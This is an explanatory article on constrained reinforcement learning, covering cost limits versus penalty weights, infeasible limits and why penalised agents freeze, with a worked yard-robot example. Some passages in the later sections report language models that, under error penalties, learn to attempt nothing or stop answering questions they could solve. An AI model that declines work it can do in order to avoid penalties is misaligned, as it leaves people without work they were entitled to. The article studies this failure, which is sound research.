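# Infeasible cost limits and frozen policies in constrained reinforcement learning

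## What are a constrained decision problem, a cost limit and a penalty?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep a measure of harm, such as collisions or strain on a motor, under a limit. Engineers use it when a single score describes the job badly. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) mention robots that must run without overloading their joints and commercial cooling systems that must be both efficient and stable. Training can go wrong if the harm counts for too much, either because no behaviour meets the limit or because the agent learns to do nothing.

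### States, actions and return

At each step, the agent is in a *state*, a description of everything relevant about its situation, and picks an *action*. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state and yield a number called the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule for picking actions that gives each available action a probability in each state. It is deterministic if it always gives one action probability 1. A policy's *return*, written J_r, is the total reward over a run, averaged over all the runs the policy could produce. (Many papers also multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. The example below doesn't use discounting.) This setup is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

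Suppose a robot at the gate of a yard has to carry a load to the far side, with people and carts moving in between. It can do three things.

| Behaviour | Return J_r | Cost J_c |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Take a detour | 4 | 0.1 |
| Go direct | 10 | 1 |

Cost here is the expected number of collisions. The robot averages one collision per crossing on the direct route and one per ten crossings on the detour. For a real robot, each row would stand for a long sequence of positions and motor commands, which the example reduces to one choice at the gate. An agent that learns from reward alone takes the direct route.

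### The cost limit

The standard way to add safety to this picture is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, and the standard book on it is by Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Altman considers a single controller with several objectives, which optimises one of them subject to inequality constraints on the others. With one reward and one cost, the problem is to find the policy π that does the following:

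maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_c is the expected total of a safety signal c, computed from c the same way J_r is computed from the reward, and d is the cost limit. A policy is *feasible* if it meets the limit. If there are several costs, each has its own limit, and a feasible policy meets all of them. In the yard with d = 0.5, waiting and taking the detour are feasible, but going direct is not.

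The limit applies to the average number of collisions per crossing, so a robot with J_c = 0.5 will still hit something on some of its trips. Once a system meets its safety requirement, further reductions in cost do not count as making it safer. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) describes this as saturation, an observation it takes from earlier work. When d = 0.5, a policy with cost 0.1 therefore has no advantage over one with cost 0.5, and is worse if it earns less reward.

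Choosing d can be difficult when the cost is an arbitrary quantity whose typical size isn't known in advance. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem for video game characters by using only costs that equal 1 when a given event happens and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the event's frequency, so a designer can directly specify that a character should stay off forbidden terrain 99% of the time.

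### The penalty

The simpler and more common approach does away with the limit. It subtracts cost from reward at a fixed rate:

maximise J_r(π) − λJ_c(π)

The number λ is the *penalty weight*. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) write the same penalty for a single step, as a penalised reward r − λc. Penalties are appealing largely because they turn the problem into an ordinary MDP with an altered reward, which any ordinary learning algorithm can train on.

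In the yard, going direct now scores 10 − λ, the detour scores 4 − 0.1λ and waiting scores 0. With λ = 2, going direct scores higher than the detour, 8 against 3.8. With λ = 10, the detour scores higher, 3 against 0. The two routes tie when 10 − λ = 4 − 0.1λ, at λ ≈ 6.67, and above λ = 40 the robot stops crossing altogether. λ is thus an exchange rate, the number of units of return deducted per collision. The limit d does not appear in the formula, so the number of collisions the trained robot ends up with depends on λ and not on d.

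Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, base their case on this difference. They argue that a badly chosen weight solves the wrong problem, rather than the right one poorly. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They then let the algorithm adjust the weight, now called a *multiplier*, during training. Of the 20 step sizes they tried, 15 brought the average to the target, with 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the nearest fixed weight that met the requirement. They concede that a finer sweep might well have found a good fixed weight between 1 and 2.15. The test is therefore evidence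 that a good fixed weight takes work to find, but it does not show that none exists.

The work of tuning weights grows quickly with the number of requirements. Roy and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal while keeping a marker in view, staying out of lava and not running out of energy. They tried seven weights for each requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With the first two requirements, two of the 49 runs gave a policy that met both and still navigated well. With all three, none of the 343 runs did. Weights also don't carry over from one robot to another. Tessler and colleagues set a torque limit of 25% for six simulated robots. A weight of 0.1 left the humanoid over the limit, at 28.5%, but cut the reward of the running "half-cheetah" from 2989.5 to −0.4.

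A penalty is still the more natural tool, as Ramirez and colleagues themselves say, for a soft preference or for a quantity with no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable. If the yard's owner merely dislikes collisions and can say roughly how much work each one loses, λ is the right thing to specify and d would be arbitrary. If the insurer demands no more than one collision in two crossings, d is the right thing to specify and λ would be arbitrary. Raising d also relaxes the requirement openly, whereas lowering λ relaxes it just as much but can pass for routine tuning.

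### The frontier, and why a robot might toss a coin

On a graph with cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical, waiting is at the origin, the detour is slightly to the right at a return of 4, and going direct is at a cost of 1 and a return of 10. If the robot tosses a weighted coin at the gate to choose between two of these behaviours, its average cost and average return both shift in proportion to the coin's bias. By varying the bias, it can reach every point on the straight line between the two. The *cost-return frontier*, the highest return achievable at each level of cost, rises steeply from the origin to the detour, then more gently to the direct route. Past a cost of 1 it is flat, because 10 is the highest return the robot can get.

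With d = 0.5 the best policy lies on the gentler stretch. If p is the share of crossings on which the robot goes direct, then:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.1 = 0.5, so p = 4/9

J_r = 4/9 × 10 + 5/9 × 4 = 6.67

The detour alone returns 4. Choosing between waiting and going direct with equal probability also has cost 0.5, but it returns only 5, which is below the frontier. The robot should therefore go direct with probability 4/9 and take the detour otherwise. Randomizing is never necessary in an ordinary MDP, where some deterministic policy is always optimal. It helps here because the cost limit falls between the costs of two behaviours, and the robot can reach the limit exactly only by mixing them.

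The yard is typical in this respect. For discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) show in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that the frontier lies on the boundary of a convex polytope (a many-sided solid without dents) whose corners are deterministic policies. With two objectives, joining neighbouring corners with straight lines gives the whole frontier. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove the corresponding result for costs averaged over an endless run, and add that the policies at neighbouring corners differ in exactly one state. Both results hold because return and cost are each a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Written in terms of those frequencies, the CMDP is a linear program, which means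 maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

It follows that very little randomness is needed. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) contains a proof that, with M limits and at least one feasible policy, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. One limit calls for one coin, in one state. Setting the coin takes some care when the state comes up more than once in a run. Say the robot should spend a share b of its time as it would under policy 1 and the rest as under policy 2, and the two policies differ only in one state, where they spend fractions ν₁ and ν₂ of their time. Luo and Pappas give the probability of taking policy 1's action in that state as:

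α = bν₁ / (bν₁ + (1 − b)ν₂)

If policy 1 visits the state twice as often as policy 2, an even split of time requires α = 2/3, not 1/2. In the yard example, the choice occurs once per crossing, so the bias is the 4/9 found above.

People may reasonably object to a machine that decides at random when to risk a collision. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, grants that randomisation is hard to sell in applications such as autonomous driving, since controlled pseudorandom numbers would make the behaviour reproducible but would not settle who is accountable for it or how to explain it. However, ruling out randomisation lowers the return by 2.67 on every crossing in the yard, and in bad cases the loss can be as large as the difference in return between the best policy and the worst. Deciding whether any deterministic policy is feasible is also NP-hard, which means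 that no known method does it efficiently for all large problems.

### Why the right penalty weight is still not enough

No value of λ makes the 4/9 policy the only solution to the penalised problem. At λ = 6.67, going direct and taking the detour both score 3.33, and so does every mixture of the two. The 4/9 policy is therefore optimal, but so are "always go direct", which incurs twice the allowed cost, and "always take the detour", which earns 2.67 less return than the 4/9 policy. At any other λ, one of the two pure behaviours is the only solution.

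Moskovitz and colleagues call the contrary belief the scalarization fallacy, and Szepesvári calls the argument for it "seriously flawed". Spoor and colleagues, for example, write that with the optimal multiplier the penalised problem is equivalent to the constrained one. This is true of the optimal value but not, in general, of the optimal policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, for a sufficiently general class of policies, the best return under the limit equals the lowest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of the best penalised score plus λd. In the yard, that minimum occurs at λ = 6.67, where it equals 3.33 + 6.67 × 0.5 = 6.67, the return of the 4/9 policy. The weight therefore gives the correct return but doesn't determine which policy earns it. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives another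 simple constrained problem whose optimal policy no linear combination of the rewards can induce.

The problem is worse for a learner that cannot randomise between behaviours. If the detour returned 0.5 instead of 4, and d were 0.2, the detour would be this learner's best feasible choice, but no weight would select it. Going direct would score higher when λ is below 10, and waiting would score higher when λ is above 10. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same result for a one-variable problem and conclude that, in general, a fixed penalty can reach only trade-offs on the outer envelope of the curve. With neural networks, the best trade-off is not guaranteed to lie there, and one cannot check without first solving the constrained problem.

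### The slope as a price

The slope of the frontier at a given limit is the return that the agent must give up for each unit by which the limit tightens. Between the direct route and the detour, the slope is 6/0.9, or about 6.67 per expected collision, which equals the tie-breaking weight for the same reason. (The best return at d = 0.5 is also 6.67, but that is a coincidence.) Between the detour and waiting, the slope is 4/0.1 = 40, so the agent gives up about six times as much return per collision avoided when it goes from the detour to waiting as when it goes from the direct route to the detour.

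Spoor and colleagues measured such curves on four navigation and four locomotion tasks in simulation, training with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 and repeating each run with ten random seeds. On a task of moving in a circle, the curve was steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it. On a button-pressing task, the slope hardly changed. For a hopping robot, the curve was steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. That last shape cannot be the true frontier over all policies, because tossing a coin to choose between policies on either side of the dent would give a higher return at the same average cost. It more likely reflects which policies the training runs found, and Spoor and colleagues report large variation between seeds and some distortion from smoothing. Still, tightening d by the same amount can reduce the return very little on one part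 of the curve and severely on another.

### Two ways to fail

A problem is *infeasible* when no policy meets the cost limit. A policy is *frozen* when the cost signal has trained it to do nothing, or almost nothing.

An infeasible limit and a frozen policy are different failures. In the yard, every limit from zero upwards is feasible as long as waiting has no cost, but the robot can still freeze. If it waits at the gate forever, it has cost 0 and forgoes the whole 6.67, yet an engineer who checks only that it meets the limit of 0.5 would approve it. The same kind of check would pass a robot that meets a limit on average torque by applying no torque at all. Tessler and colleagues note that this is always possible, and they count it in their method's favour because it gives the algorithm a feasible policy to converge to.

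## When does raising costs leave no policy that meets the limit?

An engineer who finds the yard robot too careless can raise the cost of a collision by increasing the penalty weight λ in J_r − λJ_c, or by scaling up the cost signal so that each collision counts as 10 instead of 1. The two changes are equivalent in a penalised problem, because multiplying the signal by κ turns λJ_c into λκJ_c, and only the product λκ matters. This is probably why people confuse them, but they have quite different effects in a constrained problem.

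Raising λ cannot make a problem infeasible, because the penalised problem has no cost limit. Some policy always has the highest score. In the yard, when λ is above 40, that policy is to wait.

Multiplying the cost signal by κ while leaving d alone is another matter:

κJ_c(π) ≤ d is the same condition as J_c(π) ≤ d/κ

A robot that incurs 2 per collision under a limit of 0.5 therefore has the same feasible policies as one that incurs 1 per collision under a limit of 0.25. Scaling the cost up by a factor κ effectively tightens the limit, even though the configured limit d stays the same. If the engineer also multiplies d by κ, only the units change.

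### The infeasibility test

Let c_min be the lowest cost J_c that any policy achieves. The problem is infeasible exactly when c_min > d or, after scaling, when κc_min > d, because the policy with the lowest cost meets the limit whenever any policy does. Feasibility doesn't depend on the reward, so one can test it by solving an ordinary MDP that only minimises cost. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also recommend this check in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, for the slightly stronger condition their proofs need.

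If idling has zero cost, scaling costs by κ cannot make a single limit infeasible, since κ × 0 is still 0. It only lowers the best return the robot can achieve. With κ = 10, the limit on collisions is 0.05, and the robot's best policy is to wait on half of its crossings and take the detour on the other half, for a return of 2.

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, treat the best return as a function of the limits and set it to −∞ where no policy is feasible. The frontier therefore ends on the left at c_min, and returns at limits just above c_min may show no sign that the end is near. They also note that designers often cannot tell in advance whether their limits are feasible, for instance when many users share a resource, or when the safety limits in training differ from those on the real robot.

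When the policy is a neural network, a training run that brings the cost below d shows that the problem is feasible, within sampling error, but a run that fails to do so is much weaker evidence that it is infeasible, because a better-trained policy might succeed. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an emergency-braking policy that reaches states where it can no longer satisfy its constraint. Training for 10,000 steps instead of 50 mostly fixed the problem, so the constraint was not the main cause.

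### A yard where waiting is dangerous

Suppose forklifts sometimes hit a robot standing at the gate, so that waiting costs 0.08 instead of 0. The detour still costs 0.1 and the direct route 1. The lowest achievable cost is then 0.08. With d = 0.5, the problem becomes infeasible when 0.5/κ falls below 0.08, or equivalently when κ exceeds 6.25.

| κ | Limit on collisions, d/κ | Best return, waiting costs 0 | Best return, waiting costs 0.08 |
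|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.083 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| 6.25 | 0.08 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.071 | 2.86 | no feasible policy |

Up to κ = 5, the two yards give the same results because the best policy never waits. Above that, the robot has to wait some of the time, and in the yard where waiting is dangerous, this prevents few collisions. Switching from the detour to waiting there loses 4 units of return and avoids 0.02 collisions, or 200 units per collision avoided, compared with 40 in the original yard. Raising κ from 5 to 6.25 is enough to reduce the return there to zero.

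As a limit tightens, the last policy to remain feasible is always the one with the lowest cost. In this example that policy is waiting, so the robot freezes before the problem becomes infeasible. If the forklifts were more dangerous and waiting had a cost of 0.12 instead, the detour would be the safest behaviour. The robot would then keep moving until κ = 5, and no policy would be feasible beyond that point.

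The penalised version of this yard never breaks down. Above λ = 200 the robot waits and has 0.08 collisions on average, and no larger λ lowers that figure. (If the limit were 0.07, an algorithm that raises the multiplier whenever the cost is over the limit would go on raising it forever.)

Tightening also changes which policies are tempting. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, call a policy tempting if it has a higher return than the best feasible one. At κ = 1, always going direct is tempting but always taking the detour is not. At κ = 6 in the dangerous yard, always taking the detour is tempting too, since it returns 4 and the best feasible policy returns 0.67.

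### Limits that conflict

A problem with several limits can be infeasible even though each limit would be easy to meet alone. *Approximate Solutions To Constrained Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives a very small example, with one state and two actions. The first action incurs one unit of cost A, the second incurs one unit of cost B, and the discount factor is 1/2, so the total over an endless run is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2. Every policy divides those 2 units between A and B, so a policy can bring either cost to zero only if the other is 2. If the limit on each cost is 1, choosing between the actions at random with equal probability meets both limits. If the limit on each is 0.9, no policy meets both, because the limits add up to only 1.8.

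Testing the limits one at a time would miss conflicts between them. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) addresses the general question of whether a single policy can satisfy several requirements at once. In one of its examples, a policy that reaches one state with probability 0.7 can reach another with probability at most 0.3. A policy can therefore achieve probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 together, but not 0.7 and 0.4.

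Their method rests on the fact that the achievable combinations form a convex set. If a combination lies outside the set, some choice of weights separates it from everything inside. Applied to cost limits d₁, …, d_M, this means that the problem is infeasible exactly when there are non-negative weights w₁, …, w_M for which

the lowest achievable value of w₁J₁ + … + w_M J_M is greater than w₁d₁ + … + w_M d_M

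For any given weights, computing the left-hand side means solving an ordinary MDP with a single cost. In the two-action example, weights of 1/2 each give a lowest achievable value of 1, which exceeds the allowance of 0.9, so no policy meets both limits. With one limit, the condition reduces to c_min > d, while with several limits the weights must also be found.

A required success rate is a second limit of this kind, and the idle policy violates it. Suppose a failed delivery has a cost of 1, this cost must average at most 0.1, and the robot always delivers its load when it crosses, by either route. The robot must then cross at least nine times in ten, so its lowest collision cost is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, even in the original yard, where waiting is harmless. A collision limit of 0.05, which was feasible before, is now infeasible. With d = 0.5, the largest κ that leaves any feasible policy is about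 5.56, whereas κ had no upper bound without the required success rate.

*Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) describes the same conflict on a larger scale. An agent crosses a grid of 25 by 25 cells with 45 obstacles, and on 5% of moves it ends up in a random neighbouring cell. One limit applies to collisions and the other to a measure of path length, which equals 1 if the agent never arrives and 0.396 if it takes the best route with no regard for obstacles. The path-length limit was a lenient 0.9. A collision limit of 0.0002 was feasible, though it required a longer path than a limit of 0.001 did. When the collision limit was 0.00002, no policy met both limits, and the algorithm returned one that avoided the obstacles and made for the destination only if the agent happened to end up nearby.

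The algorithm alternates between behaviour that obeys the environment's dynamics and behaviour that obeys the limits. If the first stops changing between rounds but still violates a limit, the algorithm flags the problem as infeasible. It also finds the smallest shift of the limits that would restore feasibility, which gives a starting point for repair. This assumes that the transition probabilities are known and the number of states is finite.

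### A limit of zero in a noisy world

Any chance of a collision, however small, breaks a limit of zero on the expected collision count, even though zero looks like the natural choice. Collision counts are never negative, so their average can be zero only if every count is zero, leaving aside events of probability zero. *AutoCost* (2023) accordingly notes that strictly meeting a zero limit in expectation is equivalent to being safe in every state.

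Random disturbances often make a collision possible whatever the agent does. If gusts of wind can be arbitrarily strong, for example, a drone near a wall has no policy with zero expected collisions. Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2025), in *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a controller facing random disturbances cannot in general guarantee safety with probability one without a further assumption, such as a limit on the disturbances' size. They instead allow a small probability of leaving the safe region over a whole run.

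The same reasoning applies to limits slightly above zero, but their feasibility also depends on the length of the run. If each step carries an unavoidable 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, no policy can average fewer than 0.04 collisions over 400 steps, or fewer than 0.1 over 1,000. A limit of 0.05 on the total may therefore be feasible for the shorter run but is infeasible for the longer one. Lengthening the episodes while keeping d fixed effectively tightens the limit, even if the cost is unchanged.

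### When the network is the obstacle

The tests so far cover all policies. A policy network can represent only some of them, so the lowest cost it can achieve may be above the limit even when c_min is below it. For example, a robot whose camera cannot distinguish a clear lane from a busy one must behave the same way in both.

A network that outputs a single action, with no randomisation, is also restricted, because it can represent only deterministic policies. In a finite MDP with one limit this does not affect feasibility, since some deterministic policy achieves c_min, but with two limits it can. Suppose the yard robot has a collision limit of 0.05 and must deliver on at least 40% of crossings. Waiting half the time and taking the detour half the time has a collision cost of 0.05 and delivers on 50% of crossings, so the problem is feasible. None of the three behaviours meets both limits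 on its own, because waiting never delivers and both routes have too many collisions. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives an algorithm for this restricted setting and proves that its output "infeasible" is correct. That output applies only to deterministic policies, so an engineer who gets it may do better to let the robot randomise than to raise the limit.

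### Strict feasibility

Much of the theory needs more than a feasible policy. A problem is *strictly feasible* if some policy π̄ keeps its cost below the limit with room to spare:

J_c(π̄) ≤ d − ξ for some ξ > 0

This is Slater's condition, which for a single limit means c_min < d. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, call it mild in practice because one usually knows a policy that satisfies it. In the original yard with d = 0.5, waiting satisfies it with ξ = 0.5 and the detour with ξ = 0.4.

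The slack matters because it bounds the multiplier. If J_r* is the best feasible return, their result says that any optimal multiplier λ* satisfies

λ* ≤ (J_r* − J_r(π̄)) / ξ

With the detour as π̄, the bound is (6.67 − 4)/0.4 = 6.67, the same as the tie-breaking weight found earlier. Using waiting as π̄ gives a looser bound of 13.3. Either bound lets an algorithm limit its search for λ to a finite range.

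With no slack, that range disappears. In the dangerous yard with a limit of exactly 0.08, waiting is feasible but no policy has a lower cost, and every λ from 200 upwards is an optimal multiplier. In the original yard with d = 0, the same is true for every λ from 40 upwards. A limit of zero on non-negative costs is never strictly feasible, because that would require a policy with negative cost. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, connect this setting with unstable training, because the cost can never be below zero and so the multiplier never decreases.

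Adding a safety margin to a problem without slack also makes it infeasible. The example with costs A and B comes from a proof of this. A cautious designer might approximate an endless run by its first T steps and lower each limit by enough to cover any cost that could arise later. For T = 10, the two lowered limits add up to about 1.996, but the costs of the first ten steps always add up to about 1.998. The approximation is infeasible for every T, although the original problem has a feasible policy.

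### The lowest limit an agent can guarantee

For limits on average cost, the minimal achievable limit is simply c_min. Some safety requirements, however, apply to every run and not to the average. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, consider an agent that may suffer at most Δ units of damage in a run, with probability one, where each step causes either one unit of damage or none. For each state s and action a they define k*(s, a), the smallest number of units that the agent must be allowed if it takes a in s and then acts as safely as possible. It satisfies a recursion:

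k*(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [ D(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′) ]

D is 1 if that transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The maximum is there because the guarantee must hold for every outcome the environment can produce, and the minimum is there because the agent chooses its own next action.

Suppose the detour passes two corners, and a cart has a 5% chance of hitting the robot at each. The worst case from the second corner onward is one collision. From the first corner onward it is two, one at each corner, so the detour has k* = 2, although it averages only 0.1 collisions. Waiting has k* = 0 in the original yard. In the dangerous yard, waiting has k* = 1 if a forklift can hit the waiting robot at most once. The lowest limit the robot can guarantee there is therefore one collision, while the lowest average it can achieve is 0.08.

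Castellano and colleagues compute k* by starting from zero everywhere and applying the recursion until the values stop changing. The recursion has many solutions, because adding the same constant to every entry of one solution gives another, and starting from zero leads to the smallest. A state is unsafe if every action in it has k* above Δ, and the agent can exclude such states from its search for reward.

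When the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent can learn k* by sampling, and it needs only to discover which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. If every possible transition has probability at least μ, then

N ≥ (1/μ) log(2|S|²|A|/δ)

samples of each state–action pair are enough to find them all with probability at least 1 − δ, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For 100 states, 4 actions, μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1,430 samples per pair. Unlike the usual bounds for learning a near-optimal policy, this one does not grow as the discount factor approaches 1.

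The agent must also remember how much damage it has suffered. In one example, going left earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. With a damage limit of Δ, the best policy goes left Δ times and then right. A policy without memory can guarantee the limit only by going right at once, which earns nothing. If the limit were 5 and applied only to average damage, a policy without memory could go left with probability 5/6 each time, but about a third of its runs would exceed five units.

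The guarantee has a drawback, because a one-in-a-million collision raises k* as much as a certain one. If sampling misses such a transition, the estimate of k* is too low, and the agent may treat an infeasible limit as safe. If a robot can be hit repeatedly while it waits and the run has no fixed end, k* for waiting is infinite, even when the expected number of hits is small.

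## Why does a heavily penalised agent learn to stop moving?

A robot can freeze even when the problem is feasible and a good policy exists. Sometimes the penalty is so large that waiting at the gate scores best. In other cases, crossing would score better once the robot had learned to do it well, but the penalty makes it stop practising. An engineer can't tell these cases apart by looking at a stationary robot. A threshold on the penalty weight λ separates them.

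### The freezing threshold

Call the idle policy π₀. Another policy π beats it when

J_r(π) − λJ_c(π) > J_r(π₀) − λJ_c(π₀)

If π costs more than idling, this rearranges to

λ < (J_r(π) − J_r(π₀)) / (J_c(π) − J_c(π₀))

The right-hand side is the extra return that π earns per unit of extra cost. The *freezing threshold* is the largest value of this ratio over all policies. Once λ exceeds it, idling has the highest penalised return.

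Waiting in the yard has zero return and zero cost, so each ratio is return divided by cost. The ratio is 10 for the direct route and 40 for the detour, and no mixture of behaviours exceeds 40. The freezing threshold is therefore 40, which matches the earlier comparison of scores, where the robot stopped crossing at weights above 40. On the graph of return against cost, the threshold is the slope of the frontier at the idle policy.

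The threshold depends on the single best ratio, so it can drop suddenly. If a parked lorry blocks the detour, the threshold falls from 40 to 10, and a robot trained at λ = 20 no longer has a reason to cross. Halving the reward for a delivery also halves the threshold. But if some policy earns more than idling at no extra cost, no penalty can make idling the best choice. This was true in the yard where waiting cost 0.12 and the detour cost 0.1.

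Penalties on different things also add up. Suppose the engineer penalises collisions at λ = 20 and motor strain at 1.5 per unit, and the detour causes 2 units of strain. The detour earns a reward of 4 but loses 2 for expected collisions and 3 for strain, so it scores −1. The direct route scores even lower, so the robot waits. With either penalty alone, the detour's score would have stayed positive.

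Without any reward for the task, every ratio is zero or less, and any penalty is enough to freeze the agent. Li and Shi (2026) call this the inaction trap in *RLVP*. They trained a language model with 30 billion parameters to prove theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In one version, the only signal was a penalty for steps that produced an error. The surest way to avoid errors is to attempt nothing, and success fell to about zero in all three runs. When they added a credit for good steps, two of three runs still collapsed, but the third reached a success rate of 1.0. A threshold on λ alone cannot explain why the same signals led to such different results.

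### Freezing below the threshold

The threshold applies to an agent that already has its best policy, but a learner starts with a poor one. Suppose that early in training the robot delivers its load on only half its detours and averages 0.8 collisions per attempt. A detour then has an average return of 2 and an average cost of 0.8, so it beats waiting only if λ is below 2.5.

At λ = 10, the clumsy detour scores 2 − 8 = −6, waiting scores 0, and a skilled detour would score 4 − 1 = 3. The direct route is no better than waiting, since even a skilled robot only breaks even on it at this weight. A learner that relies on its own results therefore stops crossing, although λ is only a quarter of the freezing threshold.

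How skilled must the robot become before crossing pays? Let s run from 0 for the clumsy detour to 1 for the skilled one, and suppose that return and cost both improve in proportion to s. Crossing breaks even at

s* = (0.8λ − 2) / (0.7λ + 2)

| λ | Score of the clumsy detour | Score of the skilled detour | Skill needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 3.75 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | 3.5 | 0.36 |
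| 10 | −6 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 20 | −14 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 40 | −30 | 0 | 1 |

Raising λ from 5 to 20 takes 1.5 points off the score of a skilled detour, but it makes each early attempt lose seven times as many points. An engineer who chooses λ with the trained robot in mind will hardly notice the difference, because nearly all of it occurs early in training.

The robot gains skill by crossing, and its losses make it cross less often, so training becomes a race between the two. A small model shows how badly the race can go. Let the robot cross with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), and let training move v in whichever direction raises the average score. As long as each attempt scores −6, the average is −6p, and once p is small

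dp/dt ≈ −6p², so p ≈ 1/(6t) and the average score ≈ −1/t

where t is training time in suitable units. The average score climbs steadily towards zero, and anyone watching the learning curve would take this for progress. The robot never stops crossing completely, but its total practice grows only with the logarithm of t. To double the amount of practice, training must run for roughly the square of the time.

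In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove a law of this form for language models that gain a point for a right answer, lose λ points for a wrong one and score nothing for declining. Under their conditions, the average reward rises to zero roughly as 1/t while the model answers less and less often. One condition is that answering every question loses points on average at the start. Another is that the questions share parameters, so losses on hard questions also make the model less likely to answer easy ones.

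The yard robot could freeze in this second way even if it were not clumsy. Suppose crossing scores 2 on quiet mornings and −8 on busy ones, and the two are equally common. If the robot had a separate setting for each kind of morning, it would learn to cross on the quiet ones. With one shared setting, crossing scores −3 on average, so the robot stops crossing on quiet mornings too. Che and colleagues saw the equivalent in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which within ten updates stopped answering questions it could still solve. They also prove that the usual way to keep an agent exploring, a bonus for varied behaviour, becomes ineffective as p approaches zero, which is when the agent needs it, because the bonus's gradient vanishes along with the reward's.

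### Rare rewards and frequent costs

An agent is most likely to learn to stop moving when costs arrive early and often but the reward comes only at the end. In a standard reinforcement learning exercise, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Its documentation, *MountainCarContinuous v0*, gives the reward as 100 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for the force used, and warns that an agent that doesn't reach the target soon enough will learn not to move. For instance, if an untrained agent's random pushes lose it 5 points per run, it must reach the top on more than one run in 20 for moving to score better on average than staying still.

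Some training methods make the imbalance worse. A common way to train language models is to sample several attempts at the same task and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all receive the same reward, so it cancels out. Li and Shi point out that the penalty is then often the only signal that differs between attempts. It favours the attempts that broke the fewest rules, which usually include any that did very little.

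Still, a penalty doesn't always cause passivity. Li and Shi also trained a smaller model on command-line tasks, this time keeping the reward for success, penalising destructive commands and giving the model some help in finding permitted behaviour. Compared with training on success alone, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per task, and productive commands rose from about 4 to about 13. The model stayed active under the penalty, but it rarely solved the tasks under either scheme (10% against 12%), so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the penalty would have hurt a competent model.

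The best evidence that freezing can happen below the threshold comes from work on walking robots. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) describes standing still as a good local minimum when motion is heavily penalised, so any small change from it makes the score worse. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a four-legged robot could learn to ignore the reward for following a commanded speed, because standing still did well on several penalty terms. In both projects the penalties started small (at 30% of their final size in the first and at zero in the second) and grew during training, and the robots learned to walk. If the final penalties had been above the freezing threshold, standing still would have been the best policy at the end, however training began. The robots kept walking at full penalty, which suggests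 that the freezing came from facing large penalties before learning to walk.

Even a frequent reward can be too weak near the idle policy. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a legged robot that had only the usual reward for matching a commanded speed never made the crossing. That reward falls off exponentially with the error in speed, so a robot far below the commanded speed gains almost no reward by moving slightly faster. The paper's method adds a bonus for keeping forward speed within a band around the command.

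### Waiting until the last moment

Discounting can make a robot delay moving rather than stop altogether. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot to reach a target within six seconds. The reward came only in the last second and depended on how close the robot was to the target. Penalties for joint effort, collisions and abrupt movements applied throughout and were larger when the robot walked. The robot learned to stand still until the last moment and then run.

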